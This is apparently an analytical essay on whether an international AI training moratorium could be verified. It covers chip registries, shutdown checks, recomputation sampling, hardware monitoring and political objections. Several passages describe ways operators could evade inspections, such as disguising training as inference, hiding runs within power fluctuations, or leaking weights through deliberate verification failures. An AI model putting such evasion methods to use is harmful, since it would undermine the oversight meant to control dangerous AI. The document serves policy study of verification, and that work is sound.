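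A higher limit makes the inspectors' job much easier. If they want any unmonitored cluster to need at least five years to break the ban, they can ignore clusters of up to about 16 chips with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, about 160 with 10^25, and about 16,000 with 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide drawing more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for sites drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these are not AI sites, but someone has to rule them out. Inspectors could concentrate on very large facilities under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but under MIRI's lower limit they would also have to check university computer rooms.

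The easier job is also riskier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, so a fixed limit permits stronger models every year. They set their limit at a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute, partly to leave a margin. If the trend held, that margin was gone by August 2026. MIRI accepts that its limit would also ban runs that might prove harmless, because it thinks setting the limit too high would do much more damage.

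A fixed compute limit weakens quickly. *Taking control* (2023) also recommended a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, when the vast majority of AI development used far less. On the same threefold trend, 10^24 FLOP achieves about 30 times as much today as it did then, so a limit of equal strength would now be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

MIRI therefore wants limits that can change, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues, who suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier results on broad capability tests with less compute. In MIRI's draft, the head of the Technical Body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Lowering the training limit also means lowering the limit on unregistered chips. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to five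 chips after one year and to less than one after three. This is a large part of why the draft also restricts some research.

### Following new chips from the factory

Registering existing chips would achieve little if new ones could reach undeclared buildings. Verifiers have an advantage in preventing this, because AI chips pass through several bottlenecks on the way to a data center.

TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the logic chips, which do the calculations. It uses versions of a five-nanometer process that probably only two or three plants run. The logic chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside it, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, no other supplier works at a comparable scale. Factories need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print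 the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

Under the draft, inspectors would track each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. Scher and Thiergart rate inspections of chip factories, which would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. The same factories make phone chips, but inspectors could tell AI chips apart by their large memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI.

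Chip sales between members would normally be allowed, subject to tracking. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because chips become outdated in a few years but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Otherwise, a country might join, build up its own chip industry and leave. The council could also cap yearly chip production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before leaving.

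Chips can be diverted even when only a few factories make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s from those factories into China. Nobody was then required to account for every chip after its sale, so this is a poor test of full tracking, but it does show that tracking has to extend beyond the factory to distributors, server makers and repair shops. China also has a growing chip industry of its own, and its government would have to let foreign inspectors in. Taiwan's status is a further complication, although it already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

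The draft would stop a plant from making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a worldwide production halt feasible because so few plants would have to stop, and they think a secret factory for frontier AI chips could not be built today. But a production halt would leave existing chips in place, and they put the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. If 1% of those performed like H100s and escaped the register, their owners could together reach 10^24 FLOP in under four hours. MIRI insists on a search for existing chips for the same reason, since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

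### Proving that chips are off

As a last resort, the draft requires the operator to switch off chips if the Technical Body decides that it cannot tell whether they are doing forbidden work. Inspectors or other approved methods then have to confirm continually that the chips stay off. The "technically sufficient" claim depends heavily on this rule because the better methods of checking what chips are doing are not ready. Scher and Thiergart expect secure monitoring hardware to take two to five years. They estimate one to five years for the method of rerunning samples of declared work, and up to six for the trusted data center it needs.

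Verifying a shutdown requires much less. Inspectors can compare the site's power draw with what its chips would need, and check its backup generators. Thermal imaging may also help. If only the AI chips are off and other computers stay on, cameras or a visit can confirm this, since AI chips cannot work without racks, cooling and network cables. Scher and Thiergart give chips stacked on a table as an example of chips that are visibly not running.

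By their figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. An operator who secretly used 1,000 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days while drawing about 1.3 megawatts. If the other 99,000 were busy with permitted work, the secret run would account for 1% of the load and could be hidden by normal fluctuations, since a single large training run has been known to make a data center's consumption jump by tens of megawatts. If the site were supposed to be shut down, 1.3 megawatts would be very hard to explain.

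Measuring power more precisely would not fully close this gap, because a developer could disguise training as inference by running it about 20% slower. Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily tolerate that slowdown. But no developer could train on chips that have no power. The central claim therefore holds up well for large sites whose locations inspectors know, but it is weaker for small clusters in mixed buildings, where 16 H100s would add only about 21 kilowatts to the building's power use. Under the draft, countries would therefore be asked to avoid housing AI chips alongside other computers.

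The chips also have to stay off. If 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in seven hours, an operator could switch them on after the inspectors leave for the evening and off again before they return. Taking the chips out of their racks would help, because putting them back takes time and is easy to see on camera.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a way to do the same thing remotely, called "offline licensing". Software built into a chip counts its operations and stops the chip when its quota runs out, so the authorities could impose a halt by refusing to renew the quotas. For now, cutting the chips' power is more trustworthy. Al Ramiah and colleagues think the software could be ready within a year but rate its resistance to tampering as low. Scher and Thiergart think it very unlikely that current chips could enforce such licenses against a determined state.

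Getting a government to accept a shutdown may be harder than verifying one. Under MIRI's draft rules, each member of the Executive Council can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States could apparently veto an order to switch off an American data center, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that version, a council of 15 members decided most questions by majority. Neither power could have blocked a shutdown alone, though both might have refused to join on those terms. If one side did veto a shutdown, the other would at least know that it could no longer rely on the site.

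### The cost

MIRI describes the drawbacks of its agreement but gives no total cost. It says the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and secrets might leak during inspections. Scher and Thiergart say that switching off AI chips completely "may be very costly", because by then AI may be producing much economic value or supporting critical services.

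Sixteen H100s for $500,000 works out at about $31,000 each. At that price, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would have cost about $630 billion. This estimate is crude because chip prices vary widely. It also leaves out the buildings and everything people use the chips for, which could easily matter more in a long shutdown.

If the agreement worked as intended, it would avoid much of this cost, because companies could keep running existing models and even install new chips for them. A production halt would be more expensive, since services would shrink as chips failed. A complete shutdown would be the most expensive but the easiest to verify. The agreement's cost therefore depends on how many running chips inspectors can confirm are being used as allowed. MIRI considered destroying the chips, which could force a country that left the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding,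 but decided that the extra warning time was not clearly worth losing the chips.

### "If implemented today"

Scher and colleagues caution that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make the agreement less effective, and that the political will to adopt it does not exist. The version published under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) repeats their claim and both caveats.

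The first caveat has become more serious since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on finding new training runs and leave ordinary use of existing models mostly alone. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude had written most of the code the company merged. If a model that the agreement permits can help design its successor, inspectors also have to know what people are using it for. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring this would require more invasive controls and might even become impossible. More chips would then have to be shut down, and the agreement would cost far more than the version they describe. Their claim was easier to believe in November 2025 than it is now, though the evidence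 that inspectors could prove known chips are off has not weakened.

MIRI does not expect governments to have the political will to adopt the whole agreement at once, so it sketches a gradual path. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then start tracking chips at home and later tell each other about major training runs. After that, they would negotiate verifiable limits on training and test verification methods together. MIRI thinks a crisis or a near miss could speed this up.

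A gradual approach is more realistic, but verification becomes technically harder the longer it takes. If the approach took three years and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP today would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to stay as strict. At the rate used in the table, 16 chips could reach that lower limit in just over two months.

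## The case for verification that lets permitted AI work continue

Inspectors can confirm a shutdown fairly easily, but governments may never agree to one. Some researchers expect states to accept limits only if existing services keep running and nobody has to hand over secrets. Inspectors would then have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on running chips, without seeing the models, code or customer data. Nobody can do this reliably yet, so these researchers want governments and companies to develop the missing tools now.

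In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues sorted possible agreements by how well states could verify them. They concluded that states could not verify rules on data center computing in 2025, but could after about five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties will have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after the five years. The forecast for data centers depends on political will, which Harack and colleagues do not predict.

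The people who hold this view overlap with those who think governments could verify a halt today. MIRI's Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and MIRI also wants better tools. The two groups differ mainly over what to do until those tools exist. Until then, MIRI would switch off any chip that inspectors could not check.

### What verifiers would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and divided the problem into four claims that verifiers must confirm:

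- The declared work happened as the operator described it.
- That work obeys the rules.
- The known data centers did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared clusters.

A sensible cheater would attack whichever claim the verifiers check least well, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

Baker and colleagues only try to cover work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times MIRI's proposed limit, so a moratorium as strict as MIRI's would need checks that can detect smaller workloads. Baker and colleagues also doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give societies time to prepare defenses against new capabilities before these spread, a more modest aim than an open-ended halt.

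### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each one, fully built, is supposed to provide evidence for all four claims.

| Layer | What it observes | Access it needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | The chip's own signed record of the code and data it ran | Suitable chips, approved system software and spot checks for tampering | A capable state could probably defeat current versions |
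| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or racks | Devices on the cables, and either unencrypted traffic or the keys | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, compared with the declared work | Sensors on chips or racks, and a trusted cluster for analysis | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
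| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Regular contact between employees and verifiers | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | What employees reveal, including by contradicting each other | Staff, and an agreed range of questions | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacked systems | No cooperation from the inspected state | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

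With little preparation, states could start using the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until research and testing progress substantially. In early 2025, most of the open problems were receiving little or no work. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024, an amount that would have bought about 130 H100s.

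The layers have been described as "largely independent". If three layers each missed 30% of violations, and their failures were unrelated, only 2.7% of violations (0.3^3) would get past all three. I would not count on a rate that low, because a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews, and a flaw in the method for re-running declared work would weaken both the sensors and the simpler network taps.

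The layers that rely on people make the technical ones harder to defeat, because tampering with chips or devices takes accomplices, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They expected the number of contributors to fall as AI took over more of the work, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

### Declare, sample and recompute

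In most of the technical proposals, inspectors repeat a random sample of the work that an operator says it has done. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version for training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record the copy's hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash alone.

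The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips and ask the operator which run had produced each hash. To test the answer, they would start from one saved version of the model, repeat the training steps that led to a later one, and check whether the resulting weights were nearly the same.

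Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, describes a newer version that covers inference too and takes its hashes from network traffic. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Declare.** The operator keeps a manifest that states which job produced which stretch of traffic.
2. **Commit.** Network taps hash the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Both sides store the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
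3. **Sample.** The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. **Open.** The operator feeds the matching data into sealed computers, which confirm that it gives the same hashes.
5. **Recompute.** The computers repeat the declared job and compare the result with the recorded one.
6. **Judge.** They check whether the rules allowed the job, for example whether it was inference with an approved model, and release a short verdict.
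7. **Investigate.** The parties follow up any mismatch.

The operator commits to its records before the verifier picks a sample, so it cannot rewrite them once it knows which ones the verifier will check.

If the operator cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its hash, the operator has failed the check. A recomputed result that differs from the record is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false declaration, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. Cankaya warns that cheaters will blame malfunctions if verifiers excuse every anomaly, and that the agreement will collapse if verifiers treat every bug as a violation. The parties would need to learn the usual causes of false alarms beforehand and agree on how to escalate. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and going no further than temporarily pausing the cluster or imposing partial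 penalties.

Even when no one is cheating, repeating AI work rarely gives exactly the same output, because tiny numerical differences between machines can change it. *DiFR* (2025) presents two methods for checking inference despite these differences. Token-DiFR reliably detects misconfigured systems from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but both sides must use the same random seed, and the result applies only to the batch as a whole. Activation-DiFR is more sensitive and can detect some small deviations from a single token. Detecting a misconfigured server is easier than catching a state that has studied the test and is trying to pass it.

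Training is harder to check. Shavit notes that researchers had already found ways to fake the transcripts used in earlier schemes, and that a determined state might spend twice the cost of a run to conceal it. One partial remedy is to make operators generate a model's starting weights by an agreed method, so that they cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. Another is to make them commit to their data and settings before training begins. Such commitments are harder to apply to reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use heavily, because much of its data is generated only during the run.

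### The odds of catching a false record

Suppose inspectors recheck 1% of all segments of work, chosen at random, and a violation spans 300 segments. Each of those segments has a 99% chance of escaping the check. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Sampling has a 63% chance of catching a violation that spans 100 segments, but only a 26% chance of catching one that spans 30. It therefore works much better against long training runs than against short experiments.

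The chance of catching false records depends more on the number of checks than on the size of the data center. If 1% of an operator's records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether there are a million records or a billion. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence.

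This could help with the earlier example of 1,000 chips training secretly in a data center of 100,000. If the operator disguised that training as permitted work, about 1% of its records would be false. The secret run would need 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so about ten random checks a day would probably expose it before then.

All of this assumes that the operator declares every segment, even if it lies about what some of them contain. If it leaves secret work out of its records, no number of checks on those records will find it. Verifiers therefore need separate evidence that the records account for everything the chips did. Network taps could provide some of it, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current a chip draws could provide more.

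The calculation also assumes that recomputing a false segment always exposes it. If that works only half the time, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 95% to 78%. If it works one time in ten, the chance is 26%. Honest jobs could also fail the check. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even if only one honest job in a million failed, inspectors would have false alarms to investigate every day.

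Shavit's version also needs inspectors to examine chips in person. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. With MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP and 20.2 million chips of that speed, the same formula gives about 4,700 inspectors.

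### Built into the chip or attached from outside

A chip's report on itself is only as trustworthy as the companies that designed and made the chip. American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's.

Some of the necessary features already exist. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software. Confidential computing seals off a calculation so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change it, and produces a signed statement of what ran. Leading chips offer versions of it, so Harack and colleagues think governments could quickly introduce checks based on it for an important part of the world's AI compute.

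Baker and colleagues are more doubtful. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high official certification. In 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

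New features would take longer still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. One of these is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Chips already sold would not have this meter, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it and another 4 years for enough chips to have it, or 5.5 to 8 years in all.

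Verifiers can bring external devices from suppliers they trust, but the operator then has to check that the devices aren't spying. This is easier because a tap or sensor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can inspect it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, though the complete system would take years. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the world's frontier AI chips are worth $630 billion, as estimated earlier, 1% would be about $6.3 billion.

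Taps differ in how much they reveal. Engineers could fit one at the boundary of an existing data center, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed theirs for sites with 100,000 chips or more. It is meant to stop the operator from secretly moving the finished model, or anything the model produced, out of the building, but it would not detect a secret training run inside. Taps between individual chips could reveal the training itself, but manufacturers would have to redesign or modify the networking hardware, some of which they package together with the chips. Sensors have a similar trade-off. Putting one on every chip would require making and installing millions, while putting one on every rack would be cheaper but less precise.

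### Keeping weights and customer data secret

Operators can safely hand over hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the underlying data, but opening a sample for inspection could expose it. Harack and colleagues propose opening samples in a neutral data center that both sides build and guard, where neither can read the other's data. Under Cankaya's plan, the data never leaves the operator's facility, even in encrypted form. Each side supplies a computer it trusts, both computers run the same checks, and a verdict comes out only if their results match.

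The operator would mainly worry that the verifier's computer could leak model weights along with its verdict. Cankaya therefore proposes splitting the outgoing optical fiber so that the operator receives an identical copy of every message. The operator's equipment would also re-send each message in a standard form, which removes signals hidden in its timing or in the light itself. A malicious computer could still leak one bit each time it failed on purpose, so the parties would agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate. Leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take 8 trillion failures, though a short secret could leak after far fewer.

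Verifiers also need to keep some information secret. For example, a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

Parts of this kind of verification already work between organizations that are not trying to attack each other. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing that data. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. An agreement among companies could therefore start with existing technology, but one between those two governments would need stronger security.

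### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are now building parts of such a system. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is combining network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped, which would leave less room for hidden data.

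Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the equipment should establish where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. Lucid's first design relies on security features in the chips, added hardware and power readings. It keeps summary measurements of network traffic but not the traffic itself, so inspectors could not later recompute everything that passed through. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately.

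One target of the 18-month project is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10%. On 16 chips, 10% is less than two chips' worth of work. If the same error persisted at a site with 100,000 chips, it could hide the work of 10,000 of them, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. Lucid says that scaling up to such a site is an unsolved problem and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

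Both companies build what they recommend, so they have a commercial interest in governments believing that verification can work. But their assessment of the field is fairly bleak. Lucid reports that Amodo, in its review, rated the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security "not on track", and found that nobody had begun attacking recomputation systems to look for weaknesses. Those gaps are also an argument for funding companies like theirs. Lucid's testing arrangement is probably the best protection against wishful thinking. The host institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results become public even if the system fails.

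## The case that no moratorium could be made trustworthy

Some skeptics think better monitoring equipment would make little difference because the main obstacle is political. In response to Anthropic's June report, the Internet Governance Project (2026), a digital policy group directed by Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that governments would not keep to a moratorium. It also argued that if they did, the moratorium would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

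### Governments that nobody could compel

The group thinks an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to take part. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union do not trust one another enough to stop, and would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect their most advanced hardware and software. Each would also have a strong incentive to cheat, because AI is supposed to bring military and commercial advantages. Even if inspectors caught every violation, a powerful government could continue anyway, because the others would have no way to force it to stop.

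Enforcement is the hardest part of this argument to answer, because the problem would remain even if the verification technology worked perfectly. A network tap might show that a state is training a forbidden model, but it cannot make the state stop. The other parties could restart their own programs without anyone's permission, which might cancel the cheater's advantage if they found out early enough, but would also end the moratorium. A great power could therefore end a moratorium whenever it liked, though it would not necessarily gain by doing so.

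The Internet Governance Project once promoted a neutral international organization to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew well enough what such a body should do, but the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it.

Research on older treaties helps explain why states resist inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The sealed computers that Cankaya proposes would protect model weights and customer data, but inspectors would still learn where a country's chips are, which an attacker would also want to know.

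### Five challenges, and two views of China

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a U.S. think tank, lists five challenges and credits Anthropic with acknowledging the first four:

1. There is too little time to build a verification system.
2. Past arms control is a poor model for AI.
3. Verifiers would have to cover every actor in the global race.
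4. A pause would need the companies that design and make chips to take part.
5. China is unlikely to cooperate, and without it a global pause is out of reach.

Anthropic did not quite acknowledge the fourth. As evidence that it did, Goldstein quotes half of a sentence, which describes a future in which AI systems build their own successors and progress depends entirely on how much compute is available. In the other half, Anthropic says that progress might depend instead on how fast those systems find more efficient algorithms. Controls on chips would do little to stop that kind of progress.

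Goldstein is right that the word "China" never appears in the June report, though Amodei's September plan did propose agreements with authoritarian governments. Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic" in September, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Goldstein still supports attempting collective action, despite the "steep odds".

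Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect instead that China would gladly sign an agreement. They argue that American companies would mostly obey it because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China would also gain, in their view, from anything that slowed the United States, because it is behind in several critical areas. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and talent.

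If refusing to sign would show that China is hostile, and signing would show that it intends to cheat, neither would be much evidence of whether an agreement would work. China's willingness to let foreign inspectors into its data centers would be much better evidence.

Dodge and Hochberg also write that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet their policy would control the sale of chips, access to them through the cloud, and even chips already in use abroad. They admit that today's controls leak, citing at least 11 Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Tracking good enough to keep chips from China would also provide much of what a moratorium needs. But export controls depend mainly on allies, while a complete register of chips would need China's help.

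### Why AI may be harder to verify than nuclear weapons

Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. At nuclear plants, inspectors measure uranium enrichment, since power stations need much less of it than bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that data centers have no similar physical trace to distinguish permitted calculations from forbidden ones. Recomputation is an attempt to create one, and MIRI's shutdown avoids the need to make this distinction.

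General-purpose inputs make this worse. Dodge and Hochberg write that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article where this appears.) *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates civilian and military AI as inseparable, and adds that commercial and military competition each drive development independently. A treaty that eased only one kind of competition would leave the other driving development.

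Concealment is harder to compare, because it depends on how well investigators can find hidden chips. AI and nuclear weapons differ more clearly in how easily they can be copied. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, whereas a stolen model is already finished and can run on any suitable chips. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) notes that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

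A small lead may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Once two countries can each destroy the other, a few extra warheads change little, but a few months' lead in AI could compound if AI speeds up AI research, though this is still conjecture. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country that pauses for 36 months while a rival six months behind secretly continues. The rival overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The rival loses its lead because it had mostly been copying the leader, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The result could be different with a stronger rival.

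Hatz also reports a more hopeful 2023 argument by Mauricio Baker, lead author of the six-layer proposal. Baker argues that if verifiers concentrate on chips and prepare early, the difficulties might shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

### Who would have to join

A halt by the leading companies would not last long if those just behind them carried on. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on December 3 between the leading models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of model capability, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index,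 puts the average gap since January at four months.

These figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap with their best internal work is probably wider.

Followers three months behind could take longer than three months to overtake a leader that stopped, because they learn partly from the leader's published ideas and models and have less left to copy as they catch up. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, which implies that about 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. If the same ratio held for a three-month gap, the followers would need about six months. That might be enough time for a short pause to study a dangerous model, but a halt of several years would have to include the followers too.

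Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks one company could use such an interval by stopping its capability research, moving staff to safety work and products, and resuming training if nobody followed. This limits what the company risks by going first. The company would still have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really paused, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

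A longer moratorium would have to bind Kimi's developer and Amazon as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most firms in the computer industry have nowhere near enough chips to train a frontier model, so the Internet Governance Project goes too far in requiring all of them to be included. The Project is closer to the truth about governments. The United States and China, which would lead the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022. If the 20.2 million frontier chips estimated earlier are spread in the same way, about 3.6 million are in other countries. If those perform like H100s, fewer than 8% of them would be enough to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in 100 days. The United States and China would therefore need to persuade every country that hosts large data centers to join the coalition or accept inspections.

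Countries that are behind would also need a reason to join. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A moratorium that preserved the American lead in AI would be open to the Soviet objection.

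### Surveillance and concentrated power

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that AI is just an application of computing, and that nobody can govern it without controlling data, chips, networks, cloud services and software. That control would restrict free expression, competition and people's freedom to try out new uses of computers. Some proposals would also involve "extraordinary centralizations of power that could backfire on their proponents".

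Supporters of verification, such as Baker and colleagues, can reply that they want to monitor specialized chips at large sites, not personal laptops. If training above 10^27 FLOP were banned, inspectors could ignore clusters of up to about 16,000 H100s, and therefore almost every business and university.

This reply is good for now, but it weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, and inspectors lower their threshold to match, the threshold would fall from 16,000 chips to 16 in a little over six years. MIRI would start at 16 chips today, so its threshold would reach a single chip much sooner. Mueller's description of the surveillance required, which is exaggerated today, would then be fairly accurate. Governments could delay this by restricting research into better algorithms, but they would then be policing what scientists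 may study.

Someone would also have to keep the register of chips and have the power to switch them off. The Internet Governance Project worries most about national security agencies. Two days before Anthropic's report, an executive order directed U.S. agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models the government should review. Developers of those models can give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before release. The program is voluntary, but the group compares it to how the United States treated encryption, which it classified as a weapon in the 1970s. The government then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians to protect its ability to spy.

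Rejecting a moratorium would not prevent this concentration of power. In June, according to Goldstein, the Commerce Department cited undefined security concerns and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, which it could do without a treaty. A fair assessment would therefore compare the powers of an international inspectorate with those that governments and AI companies are already acquiring.

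### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Tests could settle several of the skeptics' claims, at least roughly. Researchers can measure how fast followers close the gap, how often recomputation exposes a false record, and how large a data center someone can hide. China's conduct under a smaller agreement, with inspections on its own territory, would give some evidence of whether it would comply with a moratorium, though no experiment can show that in advance.

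Better verification, such as an improved network tap, would not settle the dispute over how dangerous AI is. The Internet Governance Project observes that humans are still around three years after the 2023 letter, and that U.S. unemployment is only 4.3%. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller traces the fear of artificial general intelligence to three related fallacies. If he is right, a moratorium would not be worthwhile even with perfect verification. MIRI fears human extinction, so it can reasonably accept serious drawbacks and some risk of cheating.

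Other disagreements are about values. People who agreed on every fact could still differ over how much surveillance to tolerate. Dodge and Hochberg treat American superiority as something to protect, and many people outside the United States would not.

### Why imperfect verification can be enough

Shlomit Wagman, the former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side does better by complying. She would have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which steps to slow or pause when those signs appear. They would need a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe, but not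 shared political values.

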